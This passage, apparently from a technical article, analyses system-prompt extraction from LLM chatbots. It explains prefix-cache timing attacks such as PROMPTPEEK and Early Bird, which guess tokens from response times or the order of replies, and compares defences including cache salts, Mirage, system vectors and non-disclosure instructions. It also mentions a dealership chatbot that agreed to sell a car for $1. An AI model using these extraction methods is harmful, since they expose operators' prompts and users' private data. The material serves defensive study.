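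In the experiments, T was a label for whether the attempt succeeded, rather than the text of the prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin also couldn't calculate the mutual information exactly, so they used methods that estimate it from below. They describe this as conservative, but for a defender it is the opposite, because if the true leakage is higher than the estimate, the true minimum number of queries is lower than the calculated one.

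The difference between needing a thousand queries and extracting a secret in one message is partly due to different models and methods, but leakage is also very uneven. Most attempts reveal almost nothing, and then one reply contains nearly everything. If only one query in 1,000 succeeded but revealed the whole 95-bit code, the average would be about 0.095 bits per query, still more than the ECB attack's 0.06. The gap would be wider for a longer secret, because a successful reply would reveal more bits while an ECB guess would not.

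Kaneko and Baldwin also tested less random replies, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 in one series of tests and sampling only from the most probable tokens in another. These replies leaked less information, and the attacks needed more queries. Hui and colleagues' attack worked best with the least random method, but the two experiments measured different things. Hui and colleagues used a few prepared messages and required an exact copy, so a random choice of words could easily spoil the result. Kaneko and Baldwin counted attempts until one was close enough, and more varied replies probably gave them more chances. An operator can't conclude from these results that either high or low randomness is safe.

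The models in both experiments are well behind the best models of late 2026, several of which never revealed the code in the test by Serpa and colleagues. The inverse relation between leakage and queries may still hold for the stronger models, but the figure of 1,000 queries is weak evidence about them.

MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025) discusses a further limit of Kaneko and Baldwin's measurements, which cover only what a service returns as tokens, logits or reasoning. The response times and caches of real services can also reveal information, and the measurements don't include it.

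## Do shared caches give a true one-token test, and can it be closed?

The speed of a chatbot's reply can sometimes confirm a single token of its system prompt, which the text of the reply can't do. Many servers save part of the work of processing one request and reuse it for later requests that begin the same way. If a server does this across customers, an outsider gets a faster reply when their text begins like someone else's. This timing difference is the closest counterpart to the equality test in ECB mode.

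The signal comes from the server's timing, which can reveal the system prompt even if the model refuses every request for it.

### How a prefix cache works

A language model first processes the whole input and produces the first token of its reply, then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. For each input token, it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to produce later tokens. (These keys are unrelated to encryption.) A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the tokens before it.

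Two requests that begin with the same tokens therefore have the same keys and values for that opening. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues) gives the example of one user who writes "Imagine you are an IT expert and tell me how to install Windows" and a second who then asks the same about Linux. If the server has kept the keys and values from the first request, it only has to process the last word of the second. Engineers call this store a prefix cache. A match has to start at the first token, so if the second user had begun with "Please", the server could have reused nothing.

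System prompts suit a prefix cache because every conversation with a chatbot begins with the same one. Long conversations benefit too, since each new message reaches the model with everything said before it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes an automatic mode that moves the end of the cached part forward as a conversation grows.

The saving per token is tiny. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated it for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre processor. Reading one token takes about 14 billion operations, and the processor can perform up to 312 trillion per second:

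(14 × 10⁹) / (312 × 10¹²) seconds ≈ 0.045 milliseconds

Loading the token's stored numbers takes less than a hundredth of that. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the effect on the same kind of processor with a model of similar size. With a 2,119-token opening, the time to first token was 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to read the whole opening and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was cached. The difference is 0.055 milliseconds per token, close to the estimate.

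### From a fast reply to a matched token

Someone who only types into a chatbot can't run this test on its system prompt. The application puts the real prompt in front of every message, so that prompt is always in the cache. To test a guess, an attacker needs to send the same server a request that starts with their own text. Companies that sell access to a model let every developer who signs up do this, so the attacker could be another customer of the company that runs the chatbot's model.

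The attacker can't move the stored prompt, but can choose how much of it to guess, as on Tenex. Suppose the server compares requests token by token, and the attacker already knows the first four tokens of the prompt. The fifth token is then the only unknown in the test, and a correct guess matches five stored tokens instead of four.

The table compares the five conditions of the ECB attack with two kinds of cache, one that matches single tokens and one that matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens.

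| Condition | Cookie in ECB mode | Cache matching single tokens | Cache matching 16-token blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed secret | yes | until the server discards it | until the server discards it |
| Repeatable queries | yes | yes, within rate limits | yes, within rate limits |
| One unknown unit per test | yes, by shifting the secret | yes, by lengthening the guess | whole blocks only |
| Equality test | exact | noisy | noisy |
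| Values per unit | 256 | about 150,000 | about 10⁸³ |

The test is noisy because the network and the server's workload also affect the time to first token. Song and colleagues tried to recognise a one-token match on their own server. With one measurement per guess, they identified 88% of matches and mistook 10% of non-matches for matches. With ten, they identified 99% of matches and mistook only 0.3% of non-matches. Repeating the measurement overcomes this noise, just as it overcomes random page lengths in BREACH.

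The signal is clearer on some servers than on others. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the timing gap between a match and a non-match grows with the size of the model and the length of the matching text. The gap shrinks on faster processors and almost disappears on a very busy server, where requests spend most of their time waiting in a queue.

### What two attacks recovered

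Wu and colleagues presented their attack, PROMPTPEEK, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. It exploited the way SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, processed waiting requests with the longest cache match first. A guess with one more correct token was answered before the others, so the attacker could identify it from the order of the replies without measuring milliseconds.

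They tested PROMPTPEEK in three situations, with an open model from 2023, Llama 2.

| What the attacker knew | What the attacker wanted | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template of the request | The user's entries | 99% | 99% |
| The user's text and the reply | The hidden template | 98% | 91% |
| Nothing | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% |

The second situation most resembles system-prompt extraction. The success rates in the third column include partial recoveries, which can raise them considerably. For example, without prior knowledge, PROMPTPEEK succeeded on 87% of 180 prompts from an online marketplace but completely recovered only 56 of them.

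More than 90% of the tokens took fewer than ten guesses, because the attacker used another language model to suggest likely continuations. A few took thousands. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. For a prompt containing a sentence in Turkish, the attacker did not find the sentence's first token in 1,200 guesses. These counts exclude other requests the method needs.

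Like the ECB attack, PROMPTPEEK works from left to right, so it stops at the first token the attacker can't find. An ECB attacker never has this problem, because each byte takes at most 256 guesses. Wu and colleagues suggest that operators could include rare tokens in their prompts as a defence.

Wu and colleagues ran all their tests on one local processor. A large service spreads requests over many processors with separate caches, so an attacker's guess may never reach the one that holds the secret. The researchers left this question for later work. Spreading requests gives less protection when a service sends those with the same opening to the same processor to make its caches more useful.

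Song and colleagues' attack, Early Bird, relies on the time to first token, so it doesn't need a server that sorts its requests. They set up a chatbot on a local network, running a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and gave it 200 secret system prompts. They trained a smaller model to suggest likely tokens, using the rest of the collection that the 200 prompts came from. This favours the attacker, who in practice might not have similar examples.

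Early Bird recovered tokens with 89.0% success, using an average of 5.57 guesses and about 111 requests per token. But it recovered only short stretches of text, averaging 11.58 tokens for the best 100 of the 200 prompts and 17.9 for the best 50. The longest stretch was 81 tokens.

These results are compatible because recovery stops at the first failed token. If each token had an independent 89% chance of success, an attacker would recover an average of 0.89/0.11, or about eight, tokens before the first failure. The chance of recovering 50 in a row would be about 0.3%. Song and colleagues stopped after 80 guesses at any one token, and they attribute the failures mainly to the model that suggested the guesses, not the timing test.

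An average of 5.57 guesses is far fewer than the roughly 512 an ECB attacker needs for the same amount of text, because ordinary prose is predictable. Early Bird is still slow compared with verbatim extraction. At 111 requests per token, it would take about 390,000 requests to recover a 3,500-token system prompt, even if no token failed. Verbatim extraction may take only one request if the model can be prompted to repeat its system prompt.

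### Why blocks protect free text here and not in ECB mode

Another widely used server program, vLLM, doesn't match single tokens. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that it divides the input into blocks and stores only full ones. It identifies each block by a hash, a short value computed from the text in such a way that two different texts practically never share one. If B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on are the blocks and H is the hash function, then

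h₀ = H(B₀)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ Bⱼ)

Each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. In an example with 4-token blocks, two requests share their first ten tokens, and the second request reuses the first eight. The other two are in a block whose remaining tokens differ, so vLLM recomputes the whole block.

According to Addagada, vLLM's standard block has 16 tokens, and version 0.26.0 no longer allows blocks of one. To see any signal from a block, an attacker must guess all its tokens correctly. With a vocabulary of 152,000, the number of possible blocks is

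152,000¹⁶ ≈ 10⁸³

If the attacker could test the tokens separately, 16 × 152,000, or about 2.4 million, guesses would be enough.

A block in ECB mode also has 16 units, but an attacker can align the input so that only one of them is unknown. Alignment fails here because the cache counts its blocks from the first token of each request. Filler in front of a guess shifts the guess but not the stored prompt, so the request no longer begins like the stored prompt and matches nothing.

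The figure of 10⁸³ overstates the difficulty because some token sequences are more likely than others. If each token is as hard to predict as a choice between eight equally likely options, a block has 8¹⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, realistic possibilities. At a hundred guesses per second, trying half of them would still take about 45,000 years. But a block filled with a stock phrase could be easy to guess.

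Song and colleagues proposed that servers share cached text only in blocks of two, three or four tokens, and tested how much this helps. A block of four tokens has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible values, but Early Bird's recovery rate fell only from 91.5% with single tokens to 49.0% with blocks of four. The average number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471. Short blocks slow the attack but don't stop it, so vLLM's protection depends on blocks being long enough that nobody can predict a whole one.

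### When only one field is unknown

Long blocks protect a prompt much less if the attacker already knows most of the text. Addagada gives the example of a banking assistant that turns a form into the request "Show transactions for account <n> in <month>". Anyone who uses the assistant can learn the fixed wording. If the month is known and the account number has eight digits, the number of possibilities drops from 10⁸³ to 10⁸, and to between 10⁴ and 10⁶ if the first digits identify the bank or branch.

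The attacker may not need to search. To find out whether the bank has recently handled a request about a particular account, they can test that account number directly. By Addagada's count, this takes one request whatever the block size, although it might take several on a noisy server.

The template serves the same purpose as the filler in the ECB attack, and the attacker doesn't have to arrange anything. The field must still have few possible values. Addagada cites an attack called InputSnatch that, under realistic limits on time and requests, recovered 62% of disease names from template-based prompts but only 13.5% of symptom descriptions.

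Most such fields contain users' data, not operators' instructions. An operator would expose a system prompt in this way by adding one short detail to a published prompt, such as the largest discount the chatbot may offer. A 16-character random key inside a known block would remain safe because it has too many possible values to try.

### Cache salts

A cache saves work by detecting equal text, so it needs the equality test that cryptographers could remove from encryption. The server can still restrict whose requests it compares.

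A cache salt is a value that the server adds to the first block before computing its hash:

h₀ = H(σ ‖ B₀)

where σ is the salt. Every later hash includes the one before it, so a single salt changes the whole chain. Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Architecting secure prompt caching*, compare it to an invisible first word. If Alice and Bob both send "hello" with different salts, the cache treats the two requests as different from the start, and Bob can't find out what Alice sent. Alice can still reuse her own text.

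A server can calculate the salt for a user u from a secret key K:

σ = HMACₖ(u)

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the key. In KVGov, Addagada's design for protecting caches, computing the HMAC takes just over a microsecond per request.

Salts work more like separate encryption keys than like IVs. If each visitor's cookies were encrypted under a different key, nobody could compare one visitor's ciphertext with another's, but each visitor's own cookies would still show repeated blocks. A salt that changed with every message, as an IV does, would prevent every match and make the cache useless. Unlike IVs, salts also need protection, because anyone who can send requests with another user's salt shares that user's part of the cache.

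In vLLM, the salt is optional, and the software sending a request has to supply it. Requests without a salt share a cache. The developers added the option after a public report of the timing leak, registered as CVE-2025-46570.

Giving each customer a different salt creates extra work because customers no longer share cached text. The documentation's promise of protection "without compromising performance" holds for the hash calculation but not for this extra work. If 1,000 customers use a chatbot with the 2,119-token opening that Addagada measured, the server processes the opening once with a shared cache, but 1,000 times with separate salts. At 117 milliseconds each, the repeats add nearly two minutes of computing.

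In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separating all users raised the median time to first token by 44% to 46% on a model with 14 billion parameters, and several-fold on a smaller model under heavy load. Pennas and colleagues found almost no difference when users had no text in common, as one would expect.

An operator who only wants to protect a system prompt can keep most of the benefit of caching by using one salt for the whole application. The application's users then share the cached prompt, but other customers of the same server can't test guesses against it. Users of the application could still test guesses about one another's messages if they could control the entire request.

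### Which customers share a cache today

Most large providers now separate their customers in roughly this way. Pennas and colleagues list the following boundaries.

| Service | Who can share cached text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | members of one organisation |
| Anthropic | members of one workspace, a subdivision of an organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | users of one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | users of one account or organisation |
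| Google Vertex AI | users of one project |
| vLLM on one's own server | everyone, unless requests carry salts |

Anthropic previously isolated caches by organisation. Google Cloud says that projects cannot use each other's caches for the Claude models it offers. W&B, which hosts models for developers, turns prefix caching on automatically and lets customers add a salt.

Earlier audits had mixed results. In August 2024, Song and colleagues sent repeated requests to 11 services, and seven answered the repeats faster. This showed that those seven used a cache, but it did not show that different customers shared it. A later audit by Gu and others, which Song and colleagues cite, found caching at 8 of 17 providers and some sharing across organisations. Song and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, and by December 2024 the timing difference there had become unstable.

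If the boundaries work as described, one company can't use these caches to test another company's system prompt. The risk remains mainly on servers that organisations run themselves, such as when several departments or client firms share a model without salts.

A provider that assigns the salts can also use them. For most operators this hardly matters, because the provider sees their prompts anyway. But Verma and Servan-Schreiber work for Tinfoil, a company that runs models inside trusted execution environments so that its own staff can't read customers' text. An employee who could send requests under a customer's salt could still test guesses against that text. Tinfoil therefore mixes in a second secret, which the customer's software generates and sends encrypted to the protected environment. If a customer's software doesn't supply this secret, the customer is still protected from other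 customers but not from Tinfoil.

### Sharing the opening and separating the rest

Many requests to an application begin with the same long instructions and differ only near the end. Addagada proposes leaving the common blocks unsalted and adding the salt at the first block that differs. If that is block k,

hₖ = H(σ ‖ hₖ₋₁ ‖ Bₖ)

The blocks before k keep their ordinary hashes, so everyone can reuse them. The blocks after k inherit the salt through the chain.

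With a 2,000-token common opening and 119 tokens of private text, the server would have to process about 8 blocks instead of 133. Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 for full sharing and 149.6 for none. The share of the benefit that remains is

(149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) ≈ 93%

This estimate is calculated from the earlier measurements, not from a test of the design, which vLLM's current salt option doesn't support. With a shared opening of 1,500 tokens, the estimate falls to about 63%.

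The design protects users' private text, but the opening that users share is often the system prompt. Addagada argues that salting this opening would add no security, because every user matches the same blocks and the matches reveal nothing about any one user. This is true if the attacker wants to tell users apart, but an outsider who wants the system prompt could still test guesses against the unsalted blocks, and only the block size would make this difficult. Addagada elsewhere calls the recovery of such openings prompt theft. Using one salt for the whole application at the start and another for each user at block k would protect against both attacks.

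The evidence for KVGov's security is also mostly theoretical. In simulations, attacks succeeded 100% of the time without salts and never with them, but Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. The simulated attacks also differ from the originals. The simulated version of PROMPTPEEK, for example, compares response times instead of the order of replies. The case for salts rests on the properties of the hash, which are well established.

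Pennas and colleagues' system, CacheSolidarity, decides what to separate based on how users share text. It records which user created each cached block. When a second user reuses blocks that the first created, it flags the last one they share. After that, users can reuse blocks beyond the flagged one only if they created those blocks themselves.

Suppose two people begin a request with the same long form letter and then enter different names. The second request reuses the cached work for the letter, and CacheSolidarity flags the block where the shared text ends. A third person who sends the letter with a guessed name can also reuse that work, but the server computes the rest afresh even if the guess is right, so they learn nothing about the name from the reply time.

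This leaves two gaps. If the secret is in the first block, there is no earlier block to flag. If the attacker is the first to reuse someone's text and guesses correctly at once, the match comes before the flag. In four collections of real prompts, Pennas and colleagues found that the first gap affected 0.01% to 1.35% of prompts with sensitive content, and the second 1.5% to 5%. CacheSolidarity protected about 96% of such prompts on average.

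Compared with full separation of users, this defense allowed up to 70% more reuse of cached text and up to 30% lower latency. In most tests, the time to first token stayed within 10% of that with an unrestricted cache. To reduce the slowdown further, the defense can switch off when the server is so busy that cache matches and non-matches take about the same time. An administrator has to choose the threshold for this, and setting it too low leaves exposed some timing differences that an attacker could use.

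The main alternative, SafeKV, uses rules and language models to look for sensitive content and shares everything else. It protected about 97% of the prompts in the same test, but it had to recognise each secret. It missed remarks such as "I work in the only bakery in the city", which identifies a person without a name or number. Separate compression of web pages has the same weakness. CacheSolidarity doesn't depend on interpreting the text. Its 96% figure is only for personal details in users' prompts, and Pennas and colleagues did not measure how well it protects a system prompt.

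### Delaying replies instead of repeating the work

An attacker can infer cache reuse only from when a reply arrives. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, therefore keeps the shared cache but delays some replies so that a match looks like a non-match.

Mirage counts how many different continuations each user tries after an opening that the provider has marked as sensitive. By default, the first continuation gets a normal reply. If a second follows soon after, Mirage holds back the replies to that user's further requests with the same opening until a time at which about 97% of genuine non-matches would have been answered. It delays every token of a reply by the same amount, because a late first token followed by a burst would reveal the delay. It also shuffles the order of replies to simultaneous requests, which removes the signal that PROMPTPEEK uses. Anonymous users share one count, so opening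 new connections doesn't give an attacker more undelayed guesses.

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on SGLang with three open models. Each attack had to recover a single token or a short field, so the success rates don't measure recovery of complete prompts.

| Attack | Signal | No defence | With Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | time to first token | 6.2% to 92.4% | 0% to 0.2% |
| InputSnatch | time to first token | 0% to 59.4% | 0% to 0.4% |
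| OptiLeak | order of replies | 67.6% to 81.8% | 0% |

Separating users completely gave similar protection, with attack success rates of at most 1%. But with Mirage the server could handle about 1.6 times as many requests under heavy load, because it didn't repeat any work. On one model, an ordinary first request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without a defence. During an attack, this rose to 418 milliseconds.

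An attacker could average out random delays. Mirage instead delays fast replies so that their timings have nearly the same distribution as those of slow ones, and averaging reveals less. Yan and Zhang also tried shorter delays that imitated the full range of normal response times. These averaged 10 milliseconds instead of 35 but left a clearer signal.

A small signal remains even with the longer delays. Yan and Zhang trained classifiers to distinguish matches from non-matches and scored them by how often they would pick the match from a random pair of one match and one non-match. Guessing scores 0.5. A classifier using 20 measurements of the time to first token scored 0.53, and others that also used the gaps between later tokens scored up to 0.63.

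They convert the lower score into a leak of at most

2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06

bits per request, compared with one full bit for a clear yes or no. By the same conversion, a score of 0.63 would allow up to 0.26 bits. Mirage therefore makes the attack several times more expensive, perhaps 17 times, but doesn't remove the signal altogether. Yan and Zhang argue that the server will usually have discarded the cached text before a patient attacker can finish. This is less reassuring for the system prompt of a busy chatbot, which remains in the cache because customers keep using it.

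Mirage may not cover that prompt, because it exempts text that the provider classes as public, and Yan and Zhang list standard system prompts as an example. To protect an operator's instructions, a provider has to mark them as sensitive.

### Pooled accounts and semantic caches

Providers' boundaries between organisations don't help when one organisation sends requests for many strangers. An application typically sends all its users' text to the model through the developer's single account, so the provider treats those users as one customer.

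Song and colleagues built a document-summarising service of this kind on DeepSeek's public interface. One user uploaded documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, and another used response times to guess which documents on a list the first had uploaded. The second user guessed correctly about 89% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The test only confirms whole documents that the attacker already has, but it could show, for instance, that a law firm is studying a particular company's accounts. Developers can prevent this by using a separate salt for each user where the server accepts one, as vLLM and W&B do.

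Salts don't work for semantic caches, which store finished replies instead of keys and values. When a new request is similar enough in meaning to an earlier one, the cache returns the old reply without running the model. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which a salt in a hash doesn't change.

The time difference is also much larger, since a stored reply arrives in milliseconds and a new one can take seconds. Using GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, Song and colleagues tried to detect whether another user had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. They detected 81.4% of such requests with one attempt and 95.4% with five. However, a semantic cache gives no one-token test, because differently worded requests can match. An attacker can learn what someone asked about but not the exact words.

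A server can close this channel by keeping a separate cache of replies for each user, but then users can't share any replies. Song and colleagues propose replacing personal details before searching the cache, which added about 4% to the running time in early tests. Yan and Zhang adapted Mirage to count how many different subjects a user asks about in quick succession. This reduced an attacker's success rate at picking the right topic out of ten from at least 96% to between 4% and 13%, about what guessing would achieve.

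## Which cryptographic defences protect a prompt from leaking through output?

Cache salts stop other customers from testing guesses against a stored system prompt, but they don't affect what the model writes. Replies are harder to protect than ciphertext. A ciphertext can look random to anyone without the key, but a system prompt is useful only if the replies depend on it.

Encryption also separates the intended reader, who has the key, from the attacker, who doesn't. But a chatbot's user is the intended reader of every reply and may also be the attacker.

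### Why an operator can't fully hide behaviour

The chosen-plaintext game has a version for chatbots. Suppose an outsider knows two possible system prompts, S₀ and S₁, and the chatbot runs on one of them, with equal chances. The outsider sends a query Q, reads the reply and guesses which prompt is in use. Their highest possible advantage, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as for encryption, is

δ(Q) = ½ Σᵣ |P(r | S₀, Q) − P(r | S₁, Q)|

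where the sum covers every possible reply r. If δ is 0 for every query, including every longer conversation, the two prompts always produce the same distribution of replies. They are then functionally the same, and even the operator couldn't tell them apart by using the chatbot. If δ is above 0 for some query, an outsider who repeats that query often enough can distinguish them.

Suppose a shop's chatbot mentions delivery insurance in 20% of its replies to a certain question under S₀ and in 30% under S₁. The outsider guesses S₁ if more than 25% of the replies they collect mention it.

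| Replies | Chance of identifying the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 100 | about 88% |
| 400 | about 99% |

An attacker can overcome random page lengths in BREACH with the same kind of averaging.

Chosen-plaintext security requires an attacker's advantage to be close to 0 for any two messages of equal length. A system prompt that met this requirement would have no noticeable effect, because the chatbot would reply as it would under any other prompt of the same length.

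The argument has limits that help the operator. Telling two known prompts apart is much easier than recovering an unknown one, and even that requires a query that produces different replies under each prompt. A rule triggered only by a rare keyword may never show up. Two prompts can also differ in wording but have nearly the same effect, and replies can't reveal a credential that has no influence on them. An operator can therefore hope to protect the exact wording and any credentials, but not the chatbot's behaviour.

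*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), similarly warns that even without the prompt's exact wording, attackers can almost certainly work out many of a chatbot's restrictions by using it. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) adds that someone who sees only the replies may partly recover how the instructions are organised, which tools the model uses for which tasks, and its safety policies.

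### Why random sampling is not an IV

Random sampling makes a chatbot answer the same question differently each time, much as a fresh random IV makes the same plaintext encrypt differently. But the distribution of replies still depends on the system prompt, whereas a random IV gives the encrypted block the same distribution whatever the plaintext. Seeing the IV doesn't help anyone without the key.

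An airline's chatbot that must not discuss the weather can decline in many ways, and each reveals the rule. An operator could hide the rule by raising the sampling temperature until the replies no longer followed it, but then the prompt wouldn't work.

The recipient of an encrypted message uses the key and the IV to recover the exact plaintext. A chatbot's user cannot remove randomness added to the output, so enough randomness to hide the instructions would also spoil the answer.

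### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

Changing or moving the secret, particularly by separating it from the rest of the text, transfers to system prompts better than the other two classes of defence against the older attacks. To protect a website's pages from BREACH this way, developers have to find every secret on them before compressing the rest. An operator has an easier task because they write the system prompt and can see whether it contains an access key.

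The travel planner that Yang and colleagues found had the key to a mapping service in its prompt. The developer could have kept the key in the application's ordinary code instead. The model would then write a request for a route, the code would add the key and call the mapping service, and the model would receive only the route. As long as the service doesn't send the key back, the mutual information between the model's replies and the key is zero, so an attacker can't extract the key by rephrasing the request or sending more queries.

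Operators could move other sensitive material out of the prompt besides credentials. Of the leaked prompts Yang and colleagues examined, 4.7% contained content from the application's knowledge base, including private documents, and 2.9% contained developers' personal details, such as phone numbers and home addresses. Operators can usually leave out a developer's home address because a chatbot rarely needs it. For private documents, code can check whether a user may see one before giving it to the model.

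OWASP also advises developers to enforce rules in software outside the model that always applies the same rule and keeps a record others can check. It gives the example of a bank whose system prompt limits a user's transactions to $5,000 a day. If only the model enforces the limit, a user can exceed it by talking the model into an exception. A user who reads the prompt still learns the limit if the bank's software enforces it, but can't get around it because the software rejects transactions that would exceed the limit. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the permissions it needs.

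Serpa and colleagues draw the same lesson from their test of 363 models. They also advise against letting a language model alone make decisions with serious consequences. One of their examples is a car dealership's chatbot that in 2023 accepted an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and called the deal legally binding. The user didn't have to extract anything. A price check in the dealership's software would have rejected the offer even though the model had agreed to it.

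Even if a key is moved out of the prompt, anyone who can persuade the agent to call a tool that uses it can use the key without seeing it, so the tool needs its own permission checks. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Windsurf, a programming agent, where attackers could use what they learned from a leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain configuration files.

Separation also can't protect the instructions the model has to read, such as those that set its persona, tone and procedures. OWASP's advice is mainly about making their disclosure less harmful.

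OWASP published a new edition of the list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The security company Akamai reports that the entry on system prompts became part of a broader category called Hidden Context Exposure.

### Replacing the text with a vector

Masking hid a web page's token from BREACH by writing it in a different form each time. The nearest counterpart for system prompts is the system vector, which replaces the prompt's text with numbers inside the model. *You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to refuse certain requests can't solve prompt leakage, because models need to repeat parts of their input for useful tasks such as summarising. The paper's method, SysVec, removes the prompt from the input so that the model has no prompt text to repeat.

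A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. If h(x) stands for the numbers that one chosen layer produces from the user's text x, SysVec changes them to

h(x) + αv

where v is the system vector and α sets its strength. The remaining layers then work as usual.

To find v, Cao and colleagues generate two replies to each training question. The reply y⁺ comes from the model with the written system prompt, and y⁻ comes from the model without it. They then adjust v to minimise the average of

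−log σ(β log [Pᵥ(y⁺) / P(y⁺)] − β log [Pᵥ(y⁻) / P(y⁻)])

Pᵥ is the probability of a reply with the vector, and P is the probability without it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The expression gets smaller as the vector makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely, so v gradually takes over the effect of the written prompt. The model's parameters stay the same.

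They tested the method on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on five prompts from leaked ChatGPT applications, including a game master for Dungeons & Dragons and a teacher of Stoic philosophy. For each application, they used 800 questions to find the vector and another 200 to test it. GPT-4o scored the similarity between the recovered text and the true prompt from 1 (least similar) to 10 (most similar).

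Average scores ranged from 3.57 to 8.43 without a defence, depending on the model and the attack, and from 1.20 to 3.73 with SysVec. The highest undefended score, on Llama 3, fell from 8.43 to 3.56. Even a model with no text to copy can be expected to score above 1, because a chatbot that acts as a game master can still describe what it does.

One attack combined several replies and kept the text they had in common. With a written prompt, this raised the score on Llama 3 from 3.57 to 7.53. With a system vector, the score hardly changed (2.04 and 2.02), because the replies had similar meanings but different wording. This is consistent with the vector hiding the wording while leaving the behaviour visible.

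Masking a web token gives stronger protection than a system vector in one respect, because the masked text is random and changes with every page. The system vector stays the same and has to keep its effect, so every reply still depends on it. It also has no security proof.

### What the vector costs

Cao and colleagues found that the chatbots were almost as useful with system vectors as with written prompts. On new questions written by a different model, the average usefulness score fell by 0.08 to 0.37 points across the three chatbots. Yang and colleagues got less favourable results for SysVec in 2026. They tested it and another method, Prompt Obfuscation, on 50 prompts from public collections, with about 100 ordinary questions per prompt.

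| Defence | Leak score (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added instruction | 5.25–7.09 | 6.00–7.63 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 1.12–1.14 | 4.34–5.34 |
| System vectors | 1.08–1.95 | 3.98–4.36 |

Both scores run from 1 to 10. The ranges cover three open models, except for Prompt Obfuscation, which was tested on only two. The vectors had the lowest leak score on all three models but produced much less useful replies than the written instructions did.

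Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the way the vectors are trained. A set of sample questions and replies can't cover everything a complex prompt requires. Four of the five prompts in the original test were personas or teachers, whose effect shows in almost every reply. A rule that applies only to refunds over a certain amount might never come up in 800 sample questions, in which case the vector wouldn't be trained on it.

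AREA, a competing method from Yang and colleagues, keeps the written prompt and adds trained vectors after an instruction not to disclose it. The vectors increase the model's attention to that instruction. Yang and colleagues report that AREA resists leaks about as well as SysVec and Prompt Obfuscation while improving average usefulness by more than 33%. They also designed the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

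Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2025) reported in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* that their method kept the usefulness of the original prompt, a result that conflicts with the table. *ProxyPrompt*, by Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, also replaces the original prompt with a substitute.

System vectors and AREA require access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own open model can use them, but a business that rents a commercial model through a public interface normally can't.

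### Instructions not to disclose the prompt

An operator who can't change the model can at least tell it to keep the prompt private. Das and colleagues tested this on three collections of prompts and five models, including small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared a plain instruction, a "sandwich" with instructions before and after the prompt, and a filter that blocked replies containing the prompt or a long enough piece of it. They counted an extraction as successful if the recovered text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original.

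The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the collections and three kinds of request.

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Sandwich | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% | 0–32% |
| Falcon-3 | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% | 1–7% |
| Gemma-2 | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

The plain instruction stopped every attempt on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 but made little difference on Gemma-2. On Falcon-3, the result depended heavily on the collection, with 1.36% success on one and 78.7% on another. Models differ in how well they follow an operator's instruction when a user asks for the opposite.

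The instruction figures probably don't come from three separate measurements, which makes them less reliable. For each model and collection, the published success rate is identical to two decimal places for all three kinds of request, although the rates without a defence differ.

Das and colleagues also used fixed requests they wrote by hand. *Just Ask* tested an agent that chose its next approach based on the replies. Its survey covered 41 models, but its controlled test of defences covered only four, with prompts known to the researchers. The scores measure semantic similarity between the recovered text and the original, where 1 would mean that both have the same meaning.

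| Model | No defence | Generic instruction | Attack-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The generic instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average by 6.0%. On Claude Opus 4.5 the score rose by 0.016, which may be chance. The attack-aware instruction, which described the known types of attack and how to respond to them, lowered the average by 18.4%. That figure may overstate the instruction's value in practice, because its list of attacks came from the researchers who built the attacking agent.

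Two texts about the same kind of assistant can score well above zero even if they share no specific rules, so a defence could protect most of the details and still lower the score only modestly.

### Rewording the instruction

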